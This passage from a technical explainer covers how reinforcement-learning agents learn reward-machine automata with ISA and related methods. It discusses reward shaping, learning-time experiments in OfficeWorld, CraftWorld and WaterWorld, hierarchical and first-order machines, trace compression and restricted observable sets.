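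In one Coffee run, ISA learned a new automaton around episode 300. HRL recovered quickly, while QRM took some more episodes to catch up.

### Shaping the reward by distance to acceptance

Without extra guidance, QRM has no positive value to pass back from one automaton state to the previous one until some step leads to uA. Reward shaping adds a smaller reward for progress along the way. ISA uses a form that Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999 and applies it to automaton states:

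F(u, u′) = γΦ(u′) − Φ(u), with Φ(u) = number of states − distance from u to uA

The agent adds F to the reward at each step. The distance can be the number of edges on the shortest path to uA or on the longest path that does not repeat a state. In the Coffee automaton, the choice matters only at u0. The shortest path from u0 has one edge, for coffee in the office, and the longest has two, through u1. With four states, Φ(u0) is 3 for the shortest path and 2 for the longest. Φ(u1) is 3 and Φ(uA) is 4 either way. With γ = 0.99, the extra rewards are:

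| Move | Shortest path | Longest path |
|---|---|---|
| u0 to u1 (gets coffee) | 0.99 × 3 − 3 = −0.03 | 0.99 × 3 − 2 = 0.97 |
| u0 to uA (coffee in the office) | 0.99 × 4 − 3 = 0.96 | 0.99 × 4 − 2 = 1.96 |
| u1 to uA (delivers coffee) | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| stays in u0 | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| stays in u1 | −0.03 | −0.03 |

With the shortest path, u0 and u1 count as equally close to success, even on grids where the office has no coffee machine, so the agent earns the same reward whether it gets coffee or wanders around without it. Using the longest path instead rewards the agent for getting coffee on every grid.

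Ng, Harada and Russell chose this form because it leaves the optimal policies unchanged. The discounted extra rewards over an episode of T steps sum to γᵀΦ(final state) − Φ(initial state), because the terms for the intermediate states cancel. Every successful episode ends in uA, so a faster success still has a higher return than a slower one.

No path leads from the failure state uR to uA, so ISA uses a very large number, such as a million, for the distance. Breaking a decoration then becomes far worse than running out of time, although the original reward is 0 in both cases. The agent's moves in OfficeWorld always work as intended, so it can avoid decorations completely, and the penalty doesn't change which route is best. If moves sometimes failed, the penalty could make the agent take long detours around decorations.

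### Learned and handcrafted automata compared

In 2021, Furelos-Blanco and colleagues compared agents that learned their automaton with agents that had a correct handcrafted one from the start. They ran each setting 20 times with κ = 1 and acyclic automata, and removed empty and repeated observations from the traces. They regularly tested the agent's current policy without random exploration and averaged the rewards.

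On 50 random OfficeWorld grids, agents with learned automata performed nearly as well as those with handcrafted ones. They sometimes converged more slowly because they had no useful automaton at first. The delay was most noticeable in VisitABCD, which required relearning the automaton several times. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues had already found similar results for the 2019 version of ISA, which used only QRM.

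CraftWorld is a 39 by 39 grid in which the agent collects materials and visits workstations. Its ten tasks range from "wood, then toolshed" to GetGem, which has five subgoals. For most tasks, the learned automata again did about as well as the handcrafted ones. The gap was usually larger for the three hardest tasks, where the learner sometimes hit its two-hour limit. With HRL-G, this happened in 5 of 20 runs for MakeBed, 4 for MakeAxe and 9 for GetGem. A run that timed out counted as zero reward throughout, so the average for GetGem could not exceed 0.55. With plain HRL, MakeAxe timed out 8 times and MakeBed only once, so the traces that the agent happens to find probably make a large difference.

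In WaterWorld, the agent is a ball that has to touch other moving balls in a given order of colours. Positions and speeds are continuous, so the agents used neural networks instead of tables. Learned automata matched handcrafted ones here too.

HRL usually converged faster than QRM, especially without guidance, because it can train the option for each subgoal before the agent has completed the whole task. In WaterWorld, QRM was slower even with a handcrafted automaton, which never changes, so forgetting cannot be the main reason. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues think it is harder for QRM to learn the best action for the whole task when the targets keep moving.

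These comparisons use the undiscounted sum of rewards, so they show how often the agent succeeds but not how quickly. An agent that takes 11 steps to deliver coffee scores the same as one that takes 6. The results don't show whether HRL's faster learning came with longer routes.

Guidance sped up learning in OfficeWorld. It also led the agent to informative counterexamples earlier, so the agent relearned the automaton less often late in training. Longest-path shaping worked better than shortest-path shaping in Coffee and CoffeeMail, and the two performed the same in VisitABCD, which has only one path to success. In CraftWorld, the guided agents improved more slowly at first but later overtook the others. In WaterWorld, guidance made almost no difference.

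### Later changes to the loop

*Hierarchies of Reward Machines* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2022) splits a task among several machines that can call one another. To make a book, for example, the agent must make paper and leather in either order and then visit another location. The machine for the book calls separate machines for paper and leather, and the agent treats each call as an option. The agent learns the machines for simple tasks first and reuses them in harder ones.

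This also shortens the wait for the first goal trace, because an agent starting a harder task can explore with skills it already has instead of moving at random. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues found that some tasks could be learned as a hierarchy but not as a single machine. A single machine can need exponentially more states and edges than an equivalent hierarchy.

*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* adapts the loop to unreliable labels. A trace that seems to contradict the machine may only contain a wrong label, so the paper's method, Prob-IRM, keeps a probability for each machine state. At the end of each episode, it computes an error, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. It relearns the machine when the average error since the last relearning exceeds a threshold, set to 0.6 in most of the experiments. An error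 of 0.6 corresponds to a probability of about 55%.

Prob-IRM also waits for a minimum number of episodes between relearnings, and it keeps the old machine unless the new one scores better. It drops iterative deepening, because a learner that can ignore some traces for a penalty could do that instead of reporting that more states are needed. ILASP can instead use up to ten states from the start. The agent learns its policy with a neural network and restarts policy learning each time the machine is relearned, as QRM does.

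With these changes, Prob-IRM is no longer guaranteed to stop relearning. The proof for ISA relies on every new automaton fitting all the stored counterexamples, and Prob-IRM can leave some of them unexplained. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* illustrates this with the task "visit A or B". If an extra edge carries a larger penalty than ignoring the rarer kind of trace, Prob-IRM can switch forever between a machine that accepts only A and one that accepts only B, even with perfect labels. Endless switching is unlikely in practice, however, because the number of new traces needed per switch grows quickly, from two for each of the first few switches to about 500 million for what would be the hundredth relearning.

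Prob-IRM also collects many episodes before it checks whether to relearn, much as Xu and colleagues' method collects counterexamples in batches. On Coffee, this gave it enough traces to find a good machine on the first attempt. ISA did worse with the same schedule. It failed on RGBC, a WaterWorld task with four colours that it had solved in 2021, even when the labels were perfect. ISA probably failed because it received all the conflicting traces at once, which made the learning problem too large to solve in the time allowed.

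## How learning time grows with the size of the task

Whenever ISA encounters a counterexample, it runs the automaton learner again, and the agent waits until the search for a new automaton finishes. In the 2021 experiments, total search time per run ranged from less than a second for the smallest tasks to well over an hour for the largest.

### Why the smallest automaton is hard to find

In 1978, E. Mark Gold proved that finding the smallest automaton consistent with a set of labelled sequences is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every instance in time that grows polynomially with the size of the input.

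The difficulty comes from requiring the smallest automaton that fits the sequences. Giving every distinct beginning of a sequence its own state easily produces an automaton that fits, but it is a large tree that classifies the stored sequences correctly and is useless for any other.

Gold's theorem concerns the worst case as problems grow without limit, so it doesn't imply that a four-state automaton is hard to learn. If the numbers of states and observables are fixed, so is the number of possible automata, and the time to test them all grows only in proportion to the total length of the traces. But Coffee has about 8 × 10²² possible automata, so this bound is too large to be useful in practice. The time a solver takes on tasks of this size therefore has to be measured.

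Furelos-Blanco and colleagues cite Gold's result when they discuss the limits of ISA. They list five factors that affect learning time: the number of states, the edge limit κ, the number of observables, the length of the traces, and whether the automaton may contain cycles.

### Times and examples in the 2021 experiments

The table below gives averages over up to 20 runs per task, for agents that used HRL-G. Each call to ILASP2 had a limit of two hours on a 3.4 GHz desktop processor. The times are totals for all the calls in a run, and the examples are the counterexamples used to learn the final automaton. The number of states is for the task's smallest automaton, and the number of candidate rules comes from the formula given earlier. CraftWorld and WaterWorld have no failures, so their automata have no rejecting state.

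| Task | States | Candidate rules | Time (s) | Examples | Goal examples | Runs timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 4 | 102 | 0.4 | 8.7 | 2.4 | 0 |
| CoffeeMail | 6 | 340 | 18.9 | 29.0 | 3.9 | 0 |
| VisitABCD | 6 | 340 | 163.2 | 54.9 | 1.6 | 0 |
| MakePlank | 3 | 68 | 0.2 | 4.4 | 1.4 | 0 |
| MakeShears | 5 | 272 | 2.0 | 16.2 | 3.3 | 0 |
| GetGold | 6 | 425 | 60.7 | 30.6 | 2.2 | 0 |
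| MakeBed | 7 | 612 | 2,140 | 37.1 | 3.8 | 5 |
| MakeAxe | 7 | 612 | 2,990 | 46.6 | 3.3 | 4 |
| GetGem | 8 | 833 | 6,179 | 116.8 | 1.2 | 9 |
| RGB | 4 | 117 | 3.7 | 26.9 | 7.0 | 0 |
| RGBC | 5 | 208 | 111.8 | 61.4 | 11.7 | 0 |
| RG-B | 6 | 325 | 129.5 | 48.4 | 15.4 | 0 |

The first three tasks are from OfficeWorld, the next six from CraftWorld and the last three from WaterWorld. In RGB and RGBC, the agent must touch balls in a fixed order of colours. In RG-B, it must touch a red ball before a green one, and a blue one at any time.

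From MakePlank to GetGem, the number of candidate rules grows about 12-fold and the learning time roughly 30,000-fold. The learner searches over subsets of the rules, and every added rule doubles the number of subsets.

Learning time depends on more than the number of states. CoffeeMail and VisitABCD have the same number of states and candidate rules, but VisitABCD took almost nine times as long. It has one more subgoal, and its examples were longer and there were nearly twice as many. In WaterWorld, RG-B has one more state than RGBC but needed fewer examples, and the two took about the same time. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues attribute RG-B's slightly longer time to its extra state, but the 18-second difference is smaller than the standard error of either average.

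Times also varied greatly between runs of the same task. For VisitABCD, the standard error of 44.3 seconds over 20 runs corresponds to a standard deviation of about 198 seconds, which is more than the average time. A few slow runs probably account for much of the total time.

Learning time also depends on the choice of grids. On a second set of 50 random OfficeWorld grids, CoffeeMail averaged 10.3 seconds and VisitABCD 290.2. When the agent trained on only 10 grids from the first set, CoffeeMail took 4.2 seconds and 20.6 examples. Coffee and the office never share a cell on those 10 grids, so the learner did not have to find the edges for that case.

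### Why most examples are not goal traces

In the gridworlds, the number of goal examples is usually close to the number of paths to the accepting state, uA. If the automaton lacks one of these paths, the agent eventually completes the task that way without reaching uA, and ISA stores the trace. Once the learner has added the path, the automaton accepts later traces that follow it, so ISA does not store them. For example, GetGold allows iron and wood in either order and needed 2.2 goal examples on average.

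VisitABCD has only one path but needed 1.6 goal traces on average. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues explain that the first goal trace is sometimes longer than necessary or full of irrelevant events, which makes the subgoals unclear. A simpler goal trace can then turn up as a counterexample.

A goal trace also doesn't show which of its events were necessary. Suppose the agent's first success in VisitABCD produces the trace ⟨{A}, {B}, {C}, {D}⟩. The automaton for "A, then B, then C, then D" accepts it, but so do the automata for 14 shorter sequences, such as "D" alone or "B, then D". If the trace also contains one irrelevant event, there are 30 wrong sequences. Each incomplete trace can rule out some of them. For VisitABCD, the learner needed an average of 38.1 incomplete examples and 15.2 dead-end examples. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues found that the number of dead-end examples, unlike the number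 of goal examples, did not track how many paths lead to uR. They suggest that incomplete and dead-end examples mainly refine the paths that the goal examples establish.

The number of goal examples matches the number of paths less closely in WaterWorld. RGB and RGBC each require a single order of colours but needed 7.0 and 11.7 goal examples. The agent can touch several balls at once and often touches irrelevant ones, so its early goal traces are probably harder to interpret.

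GetGem is an exception in the other direction. The agent has to visit wood, workbench, toolshed and axe in that order, and can collect iron at any point before the toolshed, so there are three possible orders. The runs that finished used only 1.2 goal examples on average, so most of them had just one. A chain of six states that follows the order in that one trace would fit every other trace ISA had stored, because any trace the chain accepts completes the task. ISA minimizes the number of states, so in these runs it must have returned an automaton with at most six states instead of the eight needed for all three orders. The average of 6,179 seconds is therefore mostly the time taken to learn part of the task.

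### Runs that timed out

The averages leave out every run in which the learner timed out, so they understate the learning time for the hardest tasks. Each of these runs had spent two hours (7,200 seconds) on a single call, so counting it as exactly 7,200 seconds gives a lower bound for the true average. The bound is 3,405 seconds for MakeBed (the average without timeouts is 2,140), 3,832 for MakeAxe (2,990) and 6,639 for GetGem (6,179).

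### The price of a higher edge limit

All these times are for κ = 1. Raising κ to 2 doubles the number of candidate rules. The time for Coffee rose from 0.4 to 1.0 seconds. For CoffeeMail, the average time rose from 18.9 to 2,253 seconds, and 5 of the 20 runs timed out. Only one run of VisitABCD finished.

Learning CoffeeMail took only slightly more examples than before (32.5 instead of 29.0), so the extra time went into the search. The number of possibilities for each pair of states grows from 6,562 at κ = 1 to about 21.5 million at κ = 2.

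None of these three tasks needs parallel edges. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues also tested CoffeeOrMail, in which the agent takes either coffee or mail to the office. Its smallest automaton has five states with κ = 1 and four with κ = 2. Learning took 0.9 seconds with κ = 1 and 1.0 seconds with κ = 2, so having one fewer state roughly offset the larger choice of edges.

Some tasks, such as "visit A or B", have no automaton with κ = 1, but with κ = 2 a task that doesn't need the second edge can take a hundred times longer to learn. The user may have to choose κ without knowing whether the task needs the second edge.

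### What symmetry breaking saves

Symmetry breaking, which stops the learner from considering the same automaton under different state names, cut the learning time from 277.4 to 18.9 seconds for CoffeeMail and from 1,070 to 163.2 seconds for VisitABCD. The time for Coffee hardly changed (0.5 and 0.4 seconds) because its automaton has only one intermediate state, so there are no names to swap. The number of examples stayed about the same in all three tasks.

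The gain for CoffeeMail is much larger than the variation between runs. The gain for VisitABCD is less certain, because the average without symmetry breaking has a standard error of 726 seconds. When Furelos-Blanco and colleagues also allowed cycles, symmetry breaking reduced the time from 4,204 to 775 seconds for CoffeeMail and from 3,293 to 1,962 seconds for VisitABCD. One run of each task timed out without symmetry breaking, and none did with it.

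GetGem timed out nine times even with symmetry breaking switched on. Later work has tried to avoid large automata by describing a task with smaller or more general parts.

### Machines that call other machines

In a hierarchy of reward machines, an edge that calls another machine also carries a condition on the current observation. If the condition holds and the called machine can take its first transition, it takes over. A stack records where to resume. When the called machine reaches its accepting state, the calling machine continues from the state at the end of the edge. If any machine reaches a rejecting state, the whole task fails. No machine may call itself, directly or through others.

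Reuse keeps a hierarchy small. Suppose one machine requires "A, then B", a second calls the first twice, a third calls the second twice, and so on up to a tenth. The ten machines have three states each, or 30 in total. A single machine for the same task needs 1,025 states because it has to list all 1,024 visits in a row. *Hierarchies of Reward Machines*, by Furelos-Blanco and colleagues, bases its proof of exponential growth on the same kind of heavy reuse.

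The learner also benefits from searching for one small machine at a time and keeping those it has already learned fixed. In a version of CraftWorld with 13 tasks, learning all the machines took an average of 1,010 to 1,623 seconds, depending on the type of grid. The tasks ranged from two-step ones to a cake recipe with four levels of calls.

For MilkBucket, a task in which the agent makes a bucket and then fills it with milk, the same learner took 1.5 seconds to learn the hierarchy and 3.2 seconds to learn the equivalent single machine. The gain is modest because the single machine has only four states. The agent could learn some larger tasks only as a hierarchy.

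The hierarchy made a much larger difference to the number of episodes. In four-room grids with lava, an agent exploring with single actions needed 128 times as many episodes to collect its goal traces for MilkBucket as one using the skills it had already learned. The learned skills helped less in open grids without lava, where an agent can easily come across every kind of event.

Hierarchies can also slow learning, because every machine in the library is another possible label for every edge. When Furelos-Blanco and colleagues let the learner call only the machines that a task needed, learning in CraftWorld was five to seven times faster and took 20% fewer examples. An agent that keeps adding to its library will therefore find each new task harder to learn, unless something selects the relevant machines first. The method also requires someone to tell the agent how many levels of calls each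 task needs.

### Labels that cover groups of objects

More general labels can also shrink an automaton. *FORM* (Ardon, Parac and colleagues, 2025) labels edges with first-order logic, which can express "any yellow checkpoint" or "all yellow checkpoints". Its test environment is a grid with numbered, coloured checkpoints and a goal cell.

An ordinary reward machine needs a separate reference to each checkpoint. For "visit any blue checkpoint", it needs one parallel edge per blue checkpoint, and therefore a higher κ. For "visit all yellow checkpoints, then the goal", it needs a state for every combination of checkpoints the agent may already have visited, which is 4 states besides the accepting one for two checkpoints and 64 for six. The first-order machine needs two, regardless of the number of checkpoints.

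To evaluate "all", the machine keeps a buffer of the observations since it entered its current state. It follows the edge once the buffer contains every yellow checkpoint, then clears the buffer. The agent still needs to know which checkpoints are left, so Ardon and colleagues add a yes-or-no indicator for each one to the policy's input. The search for the automaton becomes smaller, but the agent still has to learn where to go for each combination of remaining checkpoints.

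The new labels add four candidate rules per colour to every possible edge. This pays off when they remove enough states or edges, as the times for the learning call that produced the correct machine show:

| Task | Ordinary machine | First-order machine |
|---|---|---|
| All yellow checkpoints, then the goal | 16.3 s | 1.0 s |
| Any green checkpoint except number 12, then the goal, avoiding lava | 0.6 s | 0.5 s |
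| Any blue checkpoint, all yellow ones, number 7, then the goal | over 1 hour (timed out) | 12.8 s |

In the second task, both machines have the same number of states, and the times are nearly equal. In the third, the ordinary machine needs two more states and twice as many edges. The figures cover only the last call to ILASP, so they cannot be compared with ISA's totals for a whole run.

A machine learned with two yellow checkpoints also works unchanged with four or six, although the agent has to retrain its policy for visiting them. But the labelling function has to report each checkpoint's colour as well as its number, and a task without groups of similar objects doesn't benefit. Ardon and colleagues point out that hierarchies don't help with groups, because calls to smaller machines cannot break up an "any" or "all" condition.

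### Several automata that must all accept

A task can also consist of several requirements that the agent must meet in the same episode. In *Efficient Decomposition Identification of Deterministic Finite Automata from Examples*, Meng, An and colleagues (2025) learn a separate automaton for each part. A sequence is accepted only if every automaton accepts it.

Splitting a delivery task into one automaton per item can reduce the total number of states. If we leave out failures, a single automaton for delivering four items to the office needs 17 states, one for each of the 16 combinations of items the agent may have collected and one for success. Four separate automata, each for "get this item, then go to the office", need three states each, or 12 in total. For two items, as in CoffeeMail, the separate automata need six states and the single one only five, so splitting reduces the total only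 when the task has enough independent parts.

Meng and colleagues translate the problem into a logical formula for a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy the formula. The formula's size grows in proportion to the number of automata, but with up to the cube of the number of states in the largest one, so several small automata can give a much smaller formula than one large automaton. The solver has to find all of them together, because it is enough for one automaton to reject a negative example, and nobody has specified which one.

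Earlier methods built this formula from a tree with one node for every distinct beginning of an example. Meng and colleagues merge equivalent nodes, which in one set of examples reduced their number from about 3.4 million to 444,000. They keep a separate end node for each negative example, because if two examples shared one, the formula would require the automata to reject only one of them.

On problems that took both methods at least five seconds, the new method was 1.4 to 80.3 times as fast as the earlier decomposition method. With four symbols and six automata, it solved 1,089 of 1,090 problems, while the earlier method solved 72. Meng and colleagues did not compare either method with learning a single automaton, and they generated the examples with a program instead of collecting them from a reinforcement-learning agent. The speed-up therefore doesn't show how much time decomposition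 would save ISA.

In these tests, the user had to choose the number of automata. A second algorithm chooses this number by looking for the smallest total number of states. It solved every problem with two or four symbols in under a second, but with ten symbols it solved only 783 of 1,210 within the ten-minute limit. None of its solutions had more than ten states in total.

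## Compressing the traces

An OfficeWorld episode of 250 steps produces 251 observations, most of them empty, and the learner has to run every candidate automaton over all of them. Nearly all the learning times given so far are for shortened traces. ISA's compression has two steps:

1. Delete every empty observation.
2. Merge each run of equal consecutive observations into one.

The Coffee trace from the beginning changes as follows.

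| Stage | Trace |
|---|---|
| Raw | ⟨{}, {coffee}, {coffee}, {}, {}, {office}⟩ |
| Without empty observations | ⟨{coffee}, {coffee}, {office}⟩ |
| After merging | ⟨{coffee}, {office}⟩ |

The order of the steps matters. Deleting empty observations before merging consecutive equal ones turns ⟨{coffee}, {}, {coffee}⟩ into ⟨{coffee}⟩, while merging first would leave ⟨{coffee}, {coffee}⟩. Observations are equal only if they contain exactly the same observables, so {coffee} followed by {coffee, D} stays unchanged.

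In the 2019 version of ISA, Furelos-Blanco and colleagues merged only consecutive repeated observations, so the Coffee trace keeps its empty observations and becomes ⟨{}, {coffee}, {}, {office}⟩.

### The agent must skip the same observations

The learner receives compressed traces, but the agent still receives raw observations one by one. Suppose an automaton has two edges, from u0 to u1 and from u1 to uA, both labelled "A". It accepts the compressed trace ⟨{A}, {B}, {A}⟩. No compressed trace contains {A} twice in a row, so the training data gives the learner no reason to reject this automaton. But if the agent fed the automaton raw observations, it could reach uA just by bumping into a wall at A, because it would observe {A} twice in a row.

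Furelos-Blanco and colleagues therefore let the agent consult the automaton only when the current observation is not empty and differs from the last one. To match the definition of compression, "the last one" has to mean the last non-empty observation. Otherwise, if the agent left A for a blank cell and then returned to A, the second visit would count as new, although compression merges the two visits.

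Compression also makes edges without formulas meaningless. Such an edge fires on any observation, so on a raw trace it means that one step has passed. A compressed trace doesn't record how many steps have passed, so the edge would fire on whichever observation comes next in it. ISA forbids these edges when compression is on. As in the hand-worked example, every formula must also contain a non-negated literal, so no empty observation can satisfy it. Under these two rules, skipping empty observations never changes the automaton's state, but skipping repeats still can.

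### What compression saves

In 2021, Furelos-Blanco and colleagues ran ISA on the three OfficeWorld tasks with and without compression. The examples are again those used to learn the final automaton, and length is the average number of observations per example.

| Task | Traces | Time (s) | Examples | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | raw | 1.5 | 11.4 | 58.1 |
| Coffee | compressed | 0.4 | 8.7 | 2.8 |
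| CoffeeMail | raw | 9,315 | 34.1 | 78.1 |
| CoffeeMail | compressed | 18.9 | 29.0 | 4.0 |
| VisitABCD | raw | all runs timed out | – | – |
| VisitABCD | compressed | 163.2 | 54.9 | 5.5 |

Compression cut the time for CoffeeMail from more than two and a half hours to 19 seconds, a speed-up of about 490 times. For VisitABCD, learning produced an automaton only with compression, and the two-hour limit per call implies a speed-up of at least 44 times. Where learning succeeded both with and without compression, the automata were similar and the agents performed about equally well.

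The time falls because the logic program needs a separate copy of the rules for every step of every trace. CoffeeMail has about 2,660 steps with raw traces and 116 with compressed ones, calculated as the number of examples times their average length. This 23-fold reduction is far smaller than the reduction in time, so search time must grow much faster than the number of steps. One likely reason is that the automaton's state at any step depends on all the steps before it. On a long trace, the solver may have to follow many moves before it can rule out a choice of edges that leads to the wrong final state.

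In Coffee, the number of steps fell even more, about 27-fold, but the time fell only to about a quarter. With four states, the search is short even on raw traces, so there is less time to save.

The number of examples fell by only 24% for Coffee and 15% for CoffeeMail. The learner uses most counterexamples to work out which events matter and in what order, and compression keeps every change from one event to another.

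The few examples that compression saves are probably those needed to rule out automata that react to blank cells or repeats. The runs on raw traces also allowed edges without formulas, so the experiment measures the combined effect of compressing the traces and banning such edges. However, the ban can hardly account for a 490-fold difference in time.

### Longer episodes still cost more

Compression removes waiting and walking across blank cells but keeps every detour past an irrelevant mark. An agent can make more of these detours in a longer episode. The table shows the results on 50 grids when Furelos-Blanco and colleagues varied the maximum episode length, with compression on throughout.

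| Step limit | CoffeeMail time (s) | CoffeeMail examples | VisitABCD time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.8 | 24.8 | most runs gave no result |
| 250 | 18.9 | 29.0 | 163.2 |
| 500 | 49.1 | 33.0 | 311.9 |

On a second set of 50 grids, the compressed goal traces for VisitABCD averaged 7.1 observations with a limit of 100 steps, 8.9 with 250 and 11.2 with 500, although four observations are enough to complete the task. Learning took 130, 290 and 482 seconds, respectively. Learning time did not always increase with the step limit, however. With 100 grids from the first set, VisitABCD took about 231 seconds at both 250 and 500 steps.

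A low step limit makes the first success less likely. For VisitABCD with a limit of 100 steps, only 9 of 20 runs found a goal trace, even with 100 grids to try. The same limit was enough for Coffee. The user has to choose a limit that allows a first success by chance without filling the traces with irrelevant events, and the right value depends on how far apart the marks are.

### When different traces become the same

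Compression is only valid if empty observations never matter and seeing an observation several times in a row is equivalent to seeing it once. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues warn against using it for tasks such as "observe coffee twice in a row". Even separate visits are merged into one if only empty observations occur between them in the raw trace.

Suppose the task is to visit A, leave it and come back. ISA could fail as follows:

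1. The agent steps on A, crosses two blank cells and returns to A. The goal trace ⟨{A}, {}, {}, {A}⟩ compresses to ⟨{A}⟩, and the learner returns an automaton with one edge, from u0 to uA, labelled "A".
2. In a later episode, the agent reaches A for the first time. The automaton enters uA, but the task is still going on, so ISA stores the incomplete trace ⟨{A}⟩.
3. The learner now needs an automaton that is in uA after reading {A} and also is not in uA after reading {A}. No such automaton exists, however many states it has.

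As with "visit A or B" at κ = 1, ISA keeps adding states until a call exceeds the time limit. The guarantee of finitely many relearnings doesn't apply, because no automaton classifies all the compressed traces correctly.

The conflict may take a while to appear. If the agent passes B between its two visits to A, the goal trace compresses to ⟨{A}, {B}, {A}⟩, which is compatible with the incomplete trace ⟨{A}⟩. ISA can then learn a plausible automaton and get stuck only after a later success with only blank cells between the visits. Checking whether two stored traces of different kinds have the same compressed form would detect the problem immediately with very little computation, but ISA's published pseudocode doesn't include this check.

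The next table compares the 2019 method, which only merges repeats, with the 2021 method. In each row, the goal trace ends in success and the incomplete trace does not.

| Task | Goal trace | Incomplete trace | Merging only | Deleting, then merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get coffee, then go to the office | ⟨{coffee}, {}, {office}⟩ | ⟨{office}⟩ | different | different |
| Visit A, leave and return | ⟨{A}, {}, {A}⟩ | ⟨{A}⟩ | different | the same |
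| Visit A, then step onto a blank cell | ⟨{A}, {}⟩ | ⟨{A}⟩ | different | the same |
| Stay on A for two steps | ⟨{A}, {A}⟩ | ⟨{A}⟩ | the same | the same |

A user could keep the 2021 method for the task "visit A, leave and return" by giving blank cells their own observable, such as "corridor". The goal trace then compresses to ⟨{A}, {corridor}, {A}⟩. This makes the traces longer and adds an observable to the search. The task "stay on A for two steps" needs raw traces or an observable that records how long the agent has stayed.

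### Stutter invariance

A language (a set of sequences) is stutter-invariant if adding or removing consecutive repeats of an observation never changes whether a sequence belongs to it. Merging these repeats is safe when the goal, dead-end and incomplete traces each form a stutter-invariant language.

"Visit A, leave and return" meets this condition, because how long the agent stays on A or away from it doesn't matter. Compression still fails on this task because it also deletes empty observations, which requires that inserting or removing an empty observation anywhere in a trace never changes the trace's kind.

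If empty observations don't matter, ⟨{A}, {}, {A}⟩ must be of the same kind as ⟨{A}, {A}⟩. If repeats don't matter either, both must be of the same kind as ⟨{A}⟩. A task that meets both conditions therefore cannot count visits to A unless a different non-empty observation separates them. Compression is always safe for such a task, because deleting empty observations and merging repeats never changes a trace's kind.

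Some work builds the condition on empty observations into the machine. In *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (2024), a reward machine by convention stays in its current state whenever the observation is empty. The machine can still count the steps the agent spends on A, because the convention doesn't restrict how it handles repeated observations. But its state will be the same whether or not the agent left A for a blank cell between two of those steps.

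### Trace reduction in other methods

LRM, the method that Toro Icarte and colleagues used for the cookie task, merges repeats but does not delete empty observations. Its three test environments have rooms along a hallway, where the agent often makes the same observation many times in a row. Merging reduced a million recorded steps to about 49,000 in the cookie task and to about 26,000 and 38,000 in the other two. These roughly 20- to 40-fold reductions are similar to or larger than those for ISA's traces.

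Toro Icarte and colleagues also noticed that a machine learned from merged traces can misbehave on raw ones, but they solved the problem differently. ISA changes how the agent reads observations, while LRM restricts the machine. If an observation σ leads from u′ to u, then σ must leave the machine in u when it occurs again:

δ(u′, σ) = u implies δ(u, σ) = u

This constraint excludes the automaton with two consecutive edges labelled "A", so an LRM agent can read every raw observation without skipping any.

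The Coffee automaton satisfies the constraint for every observation that occurs on ISA's grids. It violates the constraint only for {coffee, decoration}, which would lead from u0 to u1 and then, if repeated, from u1 to uR. LRM would not reject the automaton for this, because it applies the constraint only to observations that appear in the traces.

LRM keeps the first observation separate and merges only from the second onwards, because its machine starts in u0 at the first observation and makes its first move on the second. If the agent begins with several steps in the hallway, the machine reads "hallway" first in the raw trace but would read the next room first in a fully merged one. ISA doesn't have this problem, because its automaton reads the first observation too.

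When repeats carry information, compressing them harms LRM less than ISA. LRM searches for the machine that best predicts the next observation, so a bad compression leads to a worse machine but not to a contradiction. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that LRM may find a good machine faster this way, although it will no longer find the optimal one. ISA requires the automaton to fit every trace, so a single pair of conflicting traces leaves it with no solution.

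More recent work uses the same constraint under the name "non-stuttering". *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025) translates the learning problem into a formula for a SAT solver. Each negative example is a pair of sequences that must lead to different machine states. Two examples are equivalent if their sequences differ only in how many times an event repeats in a row, so the learner can reduce the number of examples by dropping duplicates. In ISA, which stores only counterexamples, compression reduces the number only slightly.

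Shehab and colleagues also included the constraint in their 2026 method, where the learner must infer the labelling function as well as the machine. Both methods leave it optional, for cases where the user already knows that the machine is non-stuttering.

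## Restricting the set of observables

Compressed traces can still contain events that are irrelevant to the task, such as visits to the mail or to A, B, C and D in Coffee. The user can remove these events by giving ISA a restricted observable set, which contains only the observables that matter to the task. For Coffee, these are coffee, office and decoration. CoffeeMail also needs mail, and VisitABCD needs A, B, C, D and decoration.

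ISA's main experiments used all eight observables for every task. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues measured the effect of restricted sets separately in 2021.

### Fewer rules, fewer examples and shorter traces

Each observable adds two candidate rules to every possible edge. The table shows how much removing the irrelevant observables shrinks the search. The last column counts the choices for each pair of states: no edge, or an edge with one of the possible formulas.

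| Task | Observables | Candidate rules | Choices per pair of states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 8 → 3 | 102 → 42 | 6,562 → 28 |
| CoffeeMail | 8 → 4 | 340 → 180 | 6,562 → 82 |
| VisitABCD | 8 → 5 | 340 → 220 | 6,562 → 244 |

For Coffee, which has six pairs of states, the number of possible automata falls from about 8 × 10²² to about 480 million.

The learner also needs fewer examples, because it no longer has to find out which events are irrelevant. Suppose the agent's first success in Coffee produces the trace ⟨{mail}, {coffee}, {office}⟩. The automaton for "coffee, then office" accepts it, but so do the automata for six wrong sequences, such as "mail" or "mail, then office". The learner may need up to five incomplete traces before "coffee, then office" is the simplest sequence that fits, depending on which automata ILASP returns and where the agent goes. Without the mail observable,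 the goal trace becomes ⟨{coffee}, {office}⟩. The only wrong sequences left are "coffee" and "office", and the learner needs at most two incomplete traces to rule them out.

The traces also become shorter. With all eight observables, the compressed trace ⟨{coffee}, {A}, {coffee}, {mail}, {office}⟩ has five observations. Dropping A and mail leaves two empty observations, which compression deletes. The two coffee observations are then adjacent and merge, leaving ⟨{coffee}, {office}⟩.

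### The measured savings

The 2021 experiment used compressed traces throughout, so these savings come on top of those from compression.

| Task | Observables | Time (s) | Examples | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | all | 0.4 | 8.7 | 2.8 |
| Coffee | restricted | 0.3 | 6.4 | 1.5 |
| CoffeeMail | all | 18.9 | 29.0 | 4.0 |
| CoffeeMail | restricted | 1.5 | 16.1 | 2.7 |
| VisitABCD | all | 163.2 | 54.9 | 5.5 |
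| VisitABCD | restricted | 9.2 | 30.9 | 3.7 |

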